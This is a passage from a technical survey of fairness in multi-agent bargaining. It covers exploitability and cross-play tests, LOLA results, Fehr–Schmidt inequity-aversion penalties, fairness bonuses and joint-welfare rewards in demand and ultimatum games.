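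One way to measure exploitability is to freeze the agent's policy, so that it stops learning, and train a new partner against it. The partner is rewarded only for its own payoff, so it learns the best response it can find. The developer then checks what the frozen agent earns. The other way, which needs no training, is to pair the agent with a partner that always demands 7.

The table applies both tests to four agents. The last agent plays a repeated game, in which it first demands 5 and in each later round demands whatever the partner's previous demand would have left. The frozen agent's payoff is listed first.

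| Frozen agent | With a best-responding partner | With a partner fixed on 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always demands 3** | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| **Always demands 5** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Always demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Takes what is left** | 3, 7 in the long run | 3, 7 in the long run |

The tests give different results for the agent that always demands 5. The best any partner can do against it is accept an equal split, so a partner that adapts can't exploit it. Against the partner that always demands 7, it gets nothing, which is 5 below its fair share. But the partner also gets nothing, so this is a breakdown rather than successful exploitation. The developer should record both payoffs to tell the two apart.

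The tests can also disagree because training fails to find the best response. Suppose a partner has settled on demanding 5 from the agent that takes what is left. If the partner demands 7 for one round, it gets nothing in that round, and if it then returns to 5, it has lost 5 overall. If it keeps demanding 7, the agent gives way and the partner gains 2 in every later round, so it is ahead after three later rounds. A partner that explores through occasional random deviations may never discover this. The agent would then appear safe in the best-response test, even though a stubborn partner could exploit it at once.

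Neither test is the same as checking for an equilibrium. Li and Wellman (2024) explain in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that distance from a Nash equilibrium may be a sufficient measure in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria are equally good. That distance is not sufficient in bargaining. In the equilibrium where the players get 7 and 3, the player who gets 3 is 2 below its fair share.

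*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four open-weight language models on a repeated battle of the sexes, in all 12 pairings of two different models. Coordinating on opera gave seat A a payoff of 2 and seat B a payoff of 1, and coordinating on football gave the reverse. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model sat in seat A. Opera was also listed first, so the order of the options, rather than the seat, may have been the cause. Either way, these pairs were compatible and close to equilibrium, but seat B kept getting the smaller share. A developer should therefore test each agent in both seats and keep the results for each seat separate.

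Researchers have run versions of both tests on more complex agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) froze an agent that could adapt to its opponent within a game, then trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first and took a larger share of the reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against three difficult sellers, including one that refused nearly all offers. The buyer profited from all three, but its reward ranged from 0.117 to 0.695. A buyer can make some profit from a stubborn seller and still be exploited, just as an agent with a payoff of 3 can.

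An agent can be hard to exploit and still bargain badly. The agent that always demands 7 does better on the best-response test than any other, but it clashes with every partner that wants at least half. LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the partner learns, behaves similarly in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), LOLA tends to drive straight, which works against most learning opponents, but it scored −85.96 when it played itself. Stastny and colleagues prove that some conflict between avoiding exploitation and cooperating with varied partners is unavoidable in asymmetric bargaining.

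### The baseline from 2021

LOLA looked successful before researchers tested it in cross-play on a bargaining problem. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the method and reported that LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating as long as the partner did. They averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98.

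As a baseline, the 2021 working draft by Stastny and colleagues reports 40 LOLA runs on the repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). Average payoffs were (2.69, 1.34) in self-play but fell to (1.30, 0.70) in cross-play, halving the total. The cross-play average covers 40 random pairs of policies from different runs.

The payoffs also show how often the players met. Player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's is 6 whenever both choose the same concert, and 0 otherwise. The averages therefore imply that the players met in about 90 per cent of rounds in self-play and 45 per cent in cross-play (with earlier rounds counting for more). With unfamiliar partners, the trained agents did no better than two players who each tossed their own coin, who would meet half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75.

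The draft attributes the failure to how the agents enforce their conventions. Each policy could react only to the previous round, which left three simple ways to cooperate: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating. An agent that has learned to punish departures from one of these will punish a partner that is following another. LOLA agents from different runs did not have this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. The failure therefore comes from combining the method with a bargaining problem.

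Hayler and colleagues tested language models on cooperative games in 2026, with mixed results. In one game, a player who sees either a cat or a dog can signal to the other player with a light, or give up some reward to remove the wall between them. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat and coordinated well with itself. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 was the receiver and took the light to mean a dog. Each model described its own reading as the natural one. Models that wrote complete strategies as computer code did clearly worse in cross-play than in self-play, even when the same model had written both strategies.

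In price negotiations, the gap can be very small. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller when the buyer was the same model and 0.513 when the buyer was a different one. Another model, Terra, scored 0.503 and 0.504 respectively. One possible reason is that negotiators can adjust to each other before they commit, while players in the demand game cannot. However, the study used these two models only as a reference, and it never paired the sellers it trained with buyers that were the same model.

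Affonso included the demand game in a full cross-play among 16 language models, with five trials for each pairing. The models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the pie, so the demands of two models that kept to their averages would rarely add up to more than the whole pie. A model's willingness to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded, so a test of cooperativeness cannot replace a test of bargaining.

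None of these studies trains bargaining agents separately and then pairs them, so the 2021 result remains the most direct baseline. A method that improves on it should raise cross-play payoffs without making either agent easier to exploit.

### Whether changing the seed is enough

Agents from different companies will differ in more than their random seeds. Their developers will write different code and, even when following the same published method, may fill in its details differently. A matrix built from one developer's runs could therefore overstate how compatible these agents are.

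Wolski and colleagues tested this for other-play, the method that randomly relabels each agent's view of the game. They wrote 22 implementations of it for Yokai, a cooperative game, varying details such as the neural network's type and depth, the learning rate schedule and the starting weights. They trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 policies, and dropped the 11 implementations that played poorly even in self-play.

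| Pairing | Average score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Same implementation, different seeds** | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| **Different implementations** | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is negligible, so varying the seed was a good substitute for varying the code. The study covers only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one method of coordination, because a single run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

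For bargaining, the more important limit is that all the agents in Yokai have the same goal. Separate developers of bargaining agents may also choose different fairness rules. Differences in fairness rules caused the largest losses in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, and changing the seed does not reproduce such differences. A developer should therefore build the matrix in blocks, with several seeds for each fairness rule a partner might plausibly follow, and report the blocks separately.

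### Comparing whole training methods

How well a training method performs also depends on which methods other developers use. Li and Wellman treat the choice of method as a *meta-game*, in which each player picks a training method instead of a demand. The payoffs are the average results of the agents that those methods produce.

Seventeen methods were compared on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of goods. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, but they value the goods differently, so a good deal can give both more than 5. Neither player knows the other's values. One version of the game allowed ten rounds with no penalty for delay. The other allowed 30, but after each round the game had a 12.5 per cent chance of ending and any later deal lost 6.5 per cent of its value.

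Li and Wellman trained each method ten times (or made ten copies, for simple hand-written strategies) and played every policy against every other 20,000 times. They then drew ten runs per method at random, allowing repeats, calculated the payoff table of the meta-game from those runs, and analysed it. They repeated the draw a million times to measure how much each result depended on chance differences between training runs.

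For each table they found an equilibrium mixture of methods, choosing the most evenly spread one when there were several. A method's *regret* is how much less it earns against this mixture than the best available method would. They also multiplied the method's payoff against the mixture by the mixture's payoff against the method. This product, which the Nash rule also uses, is higher for deals that are both valuable and balanced.

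| Method | Regret, no cost of delay | Product | Regret, costly delay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G-Search-R-NaD** (self-play, with look-ahead search during play) | 0.002 | 44.0 | 0.000 | 43.7 |
| **FCP** (trained against a population of partners) | 1.116 | 38.7 | 0.360 | 43.3 |
| **Soft** (accepts every offer) | 3.189 | 27.0 | 1.918 | 36.0 |
| **Tough** (never accepts, and proposes only its own best deals) | 1.801 | 6.6 | 4.542 | 2.3 |

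The same four methods had the lowest regret in both versions, and three of them searched ahead during play. Tough was the best response to Soft, yet it had the lowest product in both versions. It had less regret than Soft when there was no penalty for delay and far more when delay was penalized, so a developer should test an agent under conditions that match the negotiations it will face.

Regret has the same weakness as distance from equilibrium. Suppose the meta-game had three methods, whose agents always demand 3, 5 and 7 respectively in the demand game. The most evenly spread equilibrium uses them with probabilities of 3/7, 6/35 and 2/5. Each method earns exactly 3 against that mixture, so all three have zero regret. The product separates them, at about 14.8 for the agent that demands 3, 6.4 for the one that demands 5 and 3.9 for the one that demands 7. But the agent it ranks highest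 is the one that always gives in, and only the exploitability tests would show why that agent is a poor choice for its principal.

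## Penalising unequal outcomes in the reward

If agents keep settling on lopsided splits, a developer can penalise unequal outcomes during training. Each agent's reward is then its own payoff minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the two players' payoffs. The penalty changes only the training reward, so the principal still receives the ordinary payoff.

The usual formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted to explain why people in experiments turn down free money when someone else would get much more. They called the motive *inequity aversion*. If the players' payoffs are x₁ and x₂, player 1's score is

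U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The weight α applies when player 1 is behind, and β applies when it is ahead. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. In a split of 7 and 3, the player ahead scores 7 − 2 = 5 and the player behind scores 3 − 4 = −1. Both players still score 5 in an equal split and 0 in a breakdown. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, but set no upper limit on α.

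### How α narrows the range of stable splits

Suppose the players can divide a pie of size 1 in any proportion, and player 1 gets a share x that is less than half. The gap is 1 − 2x, so player 1 scores x − α(1 − 2x). It can always score 0 instead by demanding too much and causing a breakdown. The smaller share is therefore worth having only if x − α(1 − 2x) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

x ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

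With a pie of 10, the smallest acceptable shares are as follows.

| α | Smallest share worth having |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0 |
| **0.25** | 1.67 |
| **0.5** | 2.5 |
| **0.75** | 3 |
| **1** | 3.33 |
| **4** | 4.44 |

Any exact split that gives both players at least this much is still an equilibrium, as long as β is no more than 1. The range of these splits narrows towards 5 and 5 as α grows, but if players can demand any amount, no finite α makes the equal split the only equilibrium.

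In the running example, the penalty has to remove only one kind of lopsided split, in which one player gets 3 and the other gets 7. The player who gets 3 scores 3 − 4α, which is negative once α exceeds 0.75. That player then does better by demanding 5 or 7, which leaves both players with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt describe the same trade-off in dollars: a player who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars. A player who refuses the lopsided split loses 3 and makes the other lose 7, a ratio of 7/3, which equals (1 + α)/α when α is 0.75.

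A smaller α also affects an agent's choice while it is unsure what its partner will demand. Suppose the partner demands either 5 or 7, and q is the chance of a 7. Demanding 3 scores 3 − 2α − 2αq on average, and demanding 5 scores 5(1 − q). Demanding 3 is therefore better only if q is greater than (2 + 2α)/(5 − 2α). This threshold is 40 per cent without a penalty, 56 per cent if α is 0.25 and 75 per cent if α is 0.5. A mildly penalised learner will still accept 3 from a partner that always demands 7, but it takes longer to do so, which gives a partner that is also learning more time to come down to 5.

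An α above 0.75 would not be unusual in a person. To match the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for 30 per cent, 1 for 30 per cent and 4 for 10 per cent. On these figures, 40 per cent of people would rather both sides got nothing than take 3 while the other side gets 7.

### Why β does less in a demand game

The player with 7 scores 7 − 4β. If it lowers its demand to 5, the partner still gets only the 3 it asked for, so the player's score becomes 5 − 2β. The player gives up 2 units of payoff to narrow the gap by 2, which raises its score only if β is greater than 1.

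Fehr and Schmidt rule out such values because a person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar. A developer could still give agents such values, but if β is greater than 1 for both agents, mutual demands of 3 become an equilibrium, since an agent that moves up to 5 adds 2 to its payoff and more than 2 to its penalty. The agents would get equal shares but leave 4 units of the pie unclaimed.

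The threshold is lower in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Whatever the proposer gives up goes to the responder, so each unit given up narrows the gap between them by 2. A proposer with a β above 0.5 therefore offers half even to a responder who would accept less. With a lower β, a proposer who knows the responder's α offers only the smallest share the responder will accept. The highest β in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution is 0.6, which is enough to produce equal offers in the ultimatum game but would not make a player in the demand game ask for less when sure of getting 7 against 3.

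A β below 1 can still make an uncertain agent more cautious. If the partner demands either 3 or 5, demanding 7 scores more than demanding 5 only if the chance that the partner demands 3 is greater than 5/(7 − 2β). This threshold is 71 per cent without a penalty and 83 per cent if β is 0.5. The penalty therefore makes an unequal convention less likely to form, but once one has formed, it doesn't give the player who benefits a reason to demand less.

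### What a strong penalty costs

Once α exceeds 0.75 for both agents, mutual demands of 7 also become an equilibrium, in which each agent gets nothing. An agent that lowered its demand to 5 would still get nothing, and one that lowered it to 3 would get a negative score. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, point out that when players can demand any amount, everyone demanding the whole pie is already an equilibrium. The 3/5/7 game normally avoids this problem because an agent facing a demand of 7 can still gain by taking the remaining 3 units, but the penalty removes that gain.

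Exploration can get learners out of this equilibrium, but only while it continues. An agent that switches from 7 to 5 loses nothing against a partner that demands 7, and gains whenever the partner tries 5. If both agents occasionally pick a demand at random, with each equally likely, demanding 5 will score more on average than demanding 7.

The penalty is riskier in games where the players can't coordinate on an equal outcome. In the symmetric concert game, one player gets 3 and the other gets 2 if they attend the same concert. With the penalty, the player at their less preferred concert scores 2 − α. If α is greater than 2 for both players, the only equilibrium is for each to go to their own favourite concert, where both get nothing. A developer can avoid this by letting the players alternate between concerts and applying the penalty to their average payoffs, which is one reason for the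 long-game version described below.

The next table shows how a penalised agent does in the 3/5/7 game while it is still learning, with β set to half of α. Its partner is either a self-interested learner or an agent that always demands 7. The penalised agent's payoff is listed first and excludes the penalty.

| Agent's α | Equilibria with a self-interested learner | Result with a partner fixed on 7 |
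|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3, 7 or 5, 5 or 7, 3 | 3, 7 |
| **0.5** | 3, 7 or 5, 5 or 7, 3 | 3, 7 |
| **1** | 5, 5 or 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

With an α of 1, the penalised agent never gets less than its partner in equilibrium. But it can still take 7 in equilibrium, because the self-interested partner prefers 3 to nothing and the agent's β is too small to make it ask for less. Like the house buyer's spending limit in Schelling's example, the penalty for getting less than the partner commits the agent to refusing bad deals, which protects its own principal but not the partner's.

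The commitment hurts the principal when the partner can't or won't change its demand. The principal then gets nothing, whereas an agent without the penalty would have brought back 3. If both developers choose a high α to protect their own principals, they also create the equilibrium at 7 and 7.

The penalty has no further effect once the policy is frozen. In a single round, an agent that always demands 5 behaves the same way whatever reward it was trained on, so the reward does not change its results on either exploitability test. The penalty can therefore help only during training, by making a policy of demanding 5 more likely to emerge.

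Competition can also make the penalty useless. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which several proposers compete for one responder, who can accept only the best offer. They prove that the responder ends up with the whole pie whatever the players' α and β. A proposer who offers less doesn't prevent the inequality, because another proposer makes the deal instead. They cite an experiment by Roth and co-authors in which nine people competed in this way, and sessions in four countries all reached this outcome after about five or six rounds. An agent trained with the penalty would have just as little power to insist on an equal share in a marketplace with many rivals.

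### Learning automata in two bargaining games

De Jong and colleagues tested the Fehr–Schmidt reward with simple learners called continuous action learning automata. Each automaton keeps a bell curve over the possible demands. In every round it scores the demand at the middle of the curve and one drawn at random from the curve, then moves the curve towards the better one. It also widens or narrows the curve depending on where the better demands lie.

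The pie was 100, and α was 0.6. Each experiment had 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, starting from an equal split. In the ultimatum game, only the proposer learned. The responder followed a fixed rule. In the version that allowed rejection, it rejected any offer that gave it a negative score.

| Game | β | Rejection allowed | Predicted split | Average learned split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum** | 0.7 | No | 50, 50 | 50.1, 49.9 |
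| **Ultimatum** | 0.3 | No | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| **Ultimatum** | 0.3 | Yes | 72.7, 27.3 | 72.3, 27.7 |
| **Demand game** | 0.3 | Made no difference | At least 27.3 each | 48.2, 48.2 |

The ultimatum results match the thresholds closely. A β above 0.5 kept the offers equal even without any threat of rejection. With a lower β, the proposer took everything when the responder could not refuse, and offered almost exactly the minimum the responder would accept when it could.

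The demand game is harder to interpret. De Jong and colleagues added a second step in which either agent could reject a compatible pair of demands if it scored below zero, but the agents never used it. With the original learning rule, the agents did not maintain a valid solution in any run. When both the middle of the curve and the random draw led to a breakdown, an automaton scored 0 twice and had no information about which way to move. The researchers therefore limited the size of each adjustment and changed the rule to treat the lower demand as the better one after two zeros. With these changes, all 1,000 runs succeeded.

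This change makes agents back down after a breakdown, which helps two of them reach agreement but could let a stubborn partner exploit them. The researchers didn't run the demand game without the inequality penalty. The theory allows any split that gives both sides at least 27.3, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why the agents ended up so close to equality. De Jong and colleagues report that other valid starting points made no significant difference, which suggests the learning rule was partly responsible.

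### Penalised learners against selfish ones

Torsell compares penalised learners with selfish ones in a demand game. In the main simulations, learners could demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and each pair played 50 rounds. The penalised learners applied the same weight to any gap, so α and β were equal. Each pairing had 100,000 runs with random starting beliefs about what the partner would demand, and the payoffs below exclude the penalty.

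| Pairing | Weight | Runs ending in an equal split | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two selfish learners** | 0 | 82% | 228 each |
| **Selfish with penalised** | 0.25 | 90% | 223 selfish, 236 penalised |
| **Selfish with penalised** | 0.5 | 94% | 226 selfish, 239 penalised |
| **Selfish with penalised** | 1 | 100% | 235 selfish, 240 penalised |
| **Two penalised learners** | 0.25 | 95% | 234 each |
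| **Two penalised learners** | 0.5 | 98% | 241 each |
| **Two penalised learners** | 1 | 100% | 250 each |

Two learners who split the pie equally from the first round would get 250 each. Penalised pairs came closer to this than selfish pairs mainly because they wasted fewer rounds on incompatible demands. Selfish pairs took 6.1 rounds on average to reach an equilibrium, and pairs with a weight of 0.25 took 2.8.

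In mixed pairs, the penalised learner did better because it was slower to give in. With a weight of 0.25, the penalised learner finished ahead in about 7 per cent of runs and the selfish one in only 2 per cent. At weights of 0.5 or more, the selfish learner never finished ahead, as the formula predicts for a smallest share of 2.5.

Torsell also ran the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, using a weight of 0.25. Selfish learners averaged 234 each when paired together, and penalised learners averaged 240. In mixed pairs, the selfish learner averaged 230 and the penalised one 243. A developer choosing between these two rewards would therefore do better with the penalty, whichever kind of partner the agent met. The advantage almost disappeared with demands of 4, 5 and 6, where every average was 222 or 223.

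Torsell is mainly interested in evolution. If learners with higher payoffs leave more descendants, the penalised type should take over whenever it does better against both types. Torsell checked this in 1,000 simulated populations of 200 learners each, and the penalised type took over in 990 of them. The ten exceptions were all among the 87 populations that began with 20 or fewer penalised learners.

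The results suggest that the penalty would also improve cross-play, though Torsell did not test cross-play. If agents from different pairs trained with a penalty weight of 0.25 met and each kept to its final demand, their demands would add up to exactly the whole pie about 90 per cent of the time and exceed it about 5 per cent. The same calculation for selfish pairs gave 69 and 16 per cent. Both calculations assume that the runs that didn't end in an equal split were divided evenly between the two lopsided ones.

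Torsell cautions that the evolutionary result comes from populations that contained only two types and played only one game. A third type could reverse the ranking. Against a partner that always demands 7.5, a selfish learner eventually settles for 2.5 a round, while a learner with a weight above 0.5 never settles and keeps getting nothing. The penalty is worth using when most partners are still learning, but less so when many have already committed to large demands.

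### A fairness bonus instead of a penalty

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (September 2026), Zhang, Ou and colleagues tested a different reward in the ultimatum game. Their agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how valuable each action has been in each situation. Each agent had one table for its payoff and another for fairness, and chose actions by a weighted average of the two, with weight ω on fairness and 1 − ω on payoff. The fairness table received a bonus r when both players got the same payoff, and nothing otherwise.

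Proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie, and responders chose one of the same three shares as the lowest offer they would accept. With no weight on fairness, proposers already offered half about 85 per cent of the time. Adding the fairness objective raised this to nearly 100 per cent.

With a bonus of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, most responders insisted on at least 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, more of them set their minimum at 0.3, and with a weight of 0.8 most again insisted on at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the responders trained with the 0.5 weight as forgiving. The proposers they faced almost always offered half, so a low minimum mainly saved the deal when a proposer made a low offer by chance.

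Simple arithmetic helps explain the two changes. Ignoring later rounds, accepting 0.3 gives the responder a reward of 0.3(1 − ω). Rejecting it leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and gives the responder 0.2ω, so rejection is better only if ω exceeds 0.6. When ω is small, responders have a different reason to insist on half, because doing so can teach the proposer to offer more.

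A forgiving responder looks fair in self-play because its own proposer is fair. A developer who froze it and paired it with a self-interested proposer might find that it accepted 0.3. Zhang and colleagues did not run that test, but they trained self-interested proposers, which could see only their own previous offer, together with responders that cared about fairness. Both sides settled on 0.3 when r and ω were low and on 0.5 when they were high enough. Responders can therefore enforce fairness on their own if the proposer is still learning and refusing low offers is worth enough to them.

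Agents receive the full bonus when bargaining breaks down, because two payoffs of zero count as equal. The Fehr–Schmidt penalty avoids this defect. As ω approached 1, responders became about equally likely to choose each of the three minimums, including 0.8, at which they rejected offers of half. In a demand game, the bonus would reward agents for making incompatible demands. A developer should give it only when the players reach an agreement.

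### Penalties in long games

In a game with many steps, the players may receive their rewards at different times, so a penalty calculated separately at each step would treat taking turns as constant unfairness. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, dealt with this by comparing running totals. Player i's total at step t is

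eᵢ(t) = γλ × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the reward at that step, γ is the discount the agent applies to future rewards, and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. The agent still receives its reward for the step, but the Fehr–Schmidt penalties now depend on the gap between the totals.

Suppose γλ is 0.9. If two agents take turns getting 7 and 3, the gap between their totals soon alternates between about 2.1 in one agent's favour and 2.1 in the other's. If one agent always gets 7 and the other always gets 3, the gap grows towards 40. The penalty per round for a lasting inequality is therefore ten times as large as in the original formula.

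This also lowers the thresholds, so a developer can't simply copy weights from the one-round game into a long one. For a patient agent, a permanent share of 3 against 7 stops being worth having when α reaches about 0.075 instead of 0.75. The agent that is ahead starts to lower its demand when β reaches about 0.1 instead of 1, and may then leave part of the pie unclaimed.

Hughes and colleagues tested the reward with groups of five agents in two video games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. A penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean consistently, and the group collected far more. A penalty for being behind did not help. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one area. A single agent with a penalty for being behind could keep the others from overharvesting by fining them. Each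 fine took 1 unit of reward from the sender and 50 from the target, so the group lost a great deal of reward.

An agent in Cleanup that gives up some picking time to clean creates apples for others, but lowering a demand in the demand game against a partner that has asked for 3 creates nothing for anyone. The success of β, the penalty on being ahead, in these games is therefore weak evidence that it would correct a lopsided split. Hughes and colleagues also call the agents with this penalty "quite exploitable", since cooperation depended on the whole group having it.

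### Observing and comparing payoffs

Calculating the penalty requires both players' payoffs. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's running total of payoffs. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the developer controls both sides. A policy that is frozen after training no longer needs the information, but the developer still has to guess during training what each outcome will be worth to the other principal. An agent that keeps learning after deployment needs its partner's actual payoffs, which the partner may withhold or misstate.

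The two payoffs must also be in comparable units, which brings back the problem of payoff scale. Suppose each unit of pie is worth twice as much to player 1. Dividing the pie equally then gives payoffs of 10 and 5, and player 2 scores 5 − 5α. If α is 2, that score is −5, so player 2 would rather have nothing. The only exact split that remains stable is three units for player 1 and seven for player 2, with payoffs of 6 and 7. If player 1's developer had counted the units equally, its agent would probably have learned to demand 5 and would clash with a player 2 agent that had learned to demand 7, even though both developers used the same formula and weights.

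In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with ten learning agents on different reward scales. Five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. With Hughes and colleagues' penalty, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With another fairness reward, which penalised agents for departing from a target ratio of payoffs, the low earners targeted the high earners and temporarily knocked them out of the game.

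To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's running total to its own range, so that 0 was its lowest total so far in the episode and 1 was its highest. Agents also used information passed on by the agents they could see to estimate the totals of those they couldn't. Both types of agents then cooperated more, without needing constant access to everyone's rewards.

Comparing each agent with its own best possible result resembles the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but using the range seen so far would fail in a repeated demand game. If one agent gets 7 in every round and the other gets 3, both running totals keep rising. Each agent is then always at the top of its own range, so both have a rescaled total of 1 and the penalty disappears. Taking the range from the rules of the game avoids this. In the ordinary 3/5/7 game, each agent could get at most 7, so a split of 7 and 3 would again leave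 a large gap. When each unit is worth twice as much to player 1, the best possible payoffs are 14 and 7, and an equal division of the pie gives each agent five sevenths of its best.

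## Rewarding joint welfare instead of the agent's own share

An inequality penalty protects an agent from lopsided splits by making it more willing to refuse them, so some deals fall through. A developer who cares more about agreement can reward the agent for how well both players do together. An agent that refuses a deal then loses the reward from its partner's payoff as well as its own.

### Mixing the two payoffs

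The simplest joint reward is a weighted average of the two payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent with such a reward *prosocial*. If w is the weight on the partner's payoff, player 1's reward is

U₁ = (1 − w) × u₁ + w × u₂

The agent is selfish when w = 0 and maximises the sum of the payoffs when w = ½. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid weights above ½, because an agent with such a weight may give up its own payoff even when this lowers the total.

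Agents may not need to share all of their reward to cooperate. In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) looks for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a three-player example in which each player can keep three fifths of its reward under equal sharing and three quarters under a tailored pattern of transfers.

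In the demand game, the lopsided equilibria remain for every level of sharing below w = 1. Against a partner that demands 7, the agent scores 3 + 4w if it demands 3 and 0 if it demands anything else. Against a partner that demands 3, it scores 7 − 4w if it demands 7 but only 5 − 2w if it demands 5.

Rewarding an agent partly for its partner's share changes how it behaves when it is unsure what the partner will demand. The reward can also be written as u₁ + w(u₂ − u₁), where w is the weight on the partner's share. This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with β = w and α = −w. Like an agent with an inequality penalty, a prosocial agent therefore loses reward when it is ahead, but it gains reward when its partner is ahead. If the partner demands either 5 or 7, a selfish agent switches from demanding 5 to demanding 3 once the chance of a 7 passes 40 per cent. A prosocial agent switches at 27 per cent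 when w is ¼ and at 17 per cent when w is ½. An inequality penalty raises the threshold instead.

### Sum, product and minimum in the demand game

A developer can also give both agents the same reward, calculated from a welfare function. The table shows three such rewards for each outcome of the demand game.

| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 5** | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| **7, 3** | 10 | 21 | 3 |
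| **5, 3** | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| **3, 3** | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **0, 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the sum of the agents' shares encourages agreement but gives every exact split the same reward, so agents trained in separate runs can still make incompatible demands. If runs settled on each of the three exact splits equally often, agents from different runs would divide the whole pie in a third of pairings, fail to agree in another third, and leave part of the pie unclaimed in the rest. That one-third rate of exact matches is lower than the 69 per cent that Torsell's figures imply for selfish learners.

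The product and the minimum of the two agents' shares are both highest at a 5–5 split. A developer who controls both agents and searches over pairs of demands will find that split in every run, so agents from different runs will be compatible. But agents that learn separately may not find it. Under the product, if one agent demands 3, the other scores 21 by demanding 7 and 15 by demanding 5, so neither agent can improve on a 7–3 split by changing only its own demand.

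The minimum has a different weakness. Against a partner that demands 3, every demand scores 3, so the agent has no incentive to keep demanding 7, but also none to move to 5. Both agents may then drift to 3 and waste four units. Breaking ties in favour of the larger total would prevent this waste but would also make 7 the best answer to 3 again.

The payoffs suggest, though no experiment here has shown, that joint rewards could produce more lopsided runs than selfish training. Early in training, against a partner that still demands at random, a selfish agent does best by demanding 5, while an agent trained on any of the three joint scores does best by demanding 3. Once both agents demand 3, the sum and the product reward whichever first jumps to 7.

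### Why a sum is easier to learn

At each step of a task, standard reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards. The sum of the players' payoffs fits this scheme because adding payoffs across players and then across steps gives the same total as adding them across steps first. A developer can therefore use the sum as the reward at each step and leave the algorithm unchanged.

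A product over a whole episode does not break up this way. Suppose two agents play the demand game twice and receive 7 and 3 in the first round.

| Second round | Total payoffs | Product of totals | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3, 7** | 10, 10 | 100 | 10 |
| **5, 5** | 12, 8 | 96 | 8 |
| **7, 3** | 14, 6 | 84 | 6 |

The best second round reverses the first, so if the first gives the players 3 and 7, the second should give them 7 and 3. An agent therefore needs a record of past payoffs to choose well. Rewarding the product of each round's payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because the products add up to 42 over these two rounds and 50 over two equal splits, even though both leave each player with 10.

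In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) study this problem for a single learner that serves several users. Assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do, they prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the largest expected Nash product in general. Their proof uses a learner that hands out indivisible items one at a time. Finding a policy with a nearly maximal product would solve the problem of dividing those items, which earlier work had shown to be hard even to approximate.

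Welfare Q-learning is a practical method that keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each user. At each step it adds each user's estimate to what that user has already received, then takes the action with the highest resulting welfare. In two simulated environments it did substantially better than methods that maximise a weighted sum.

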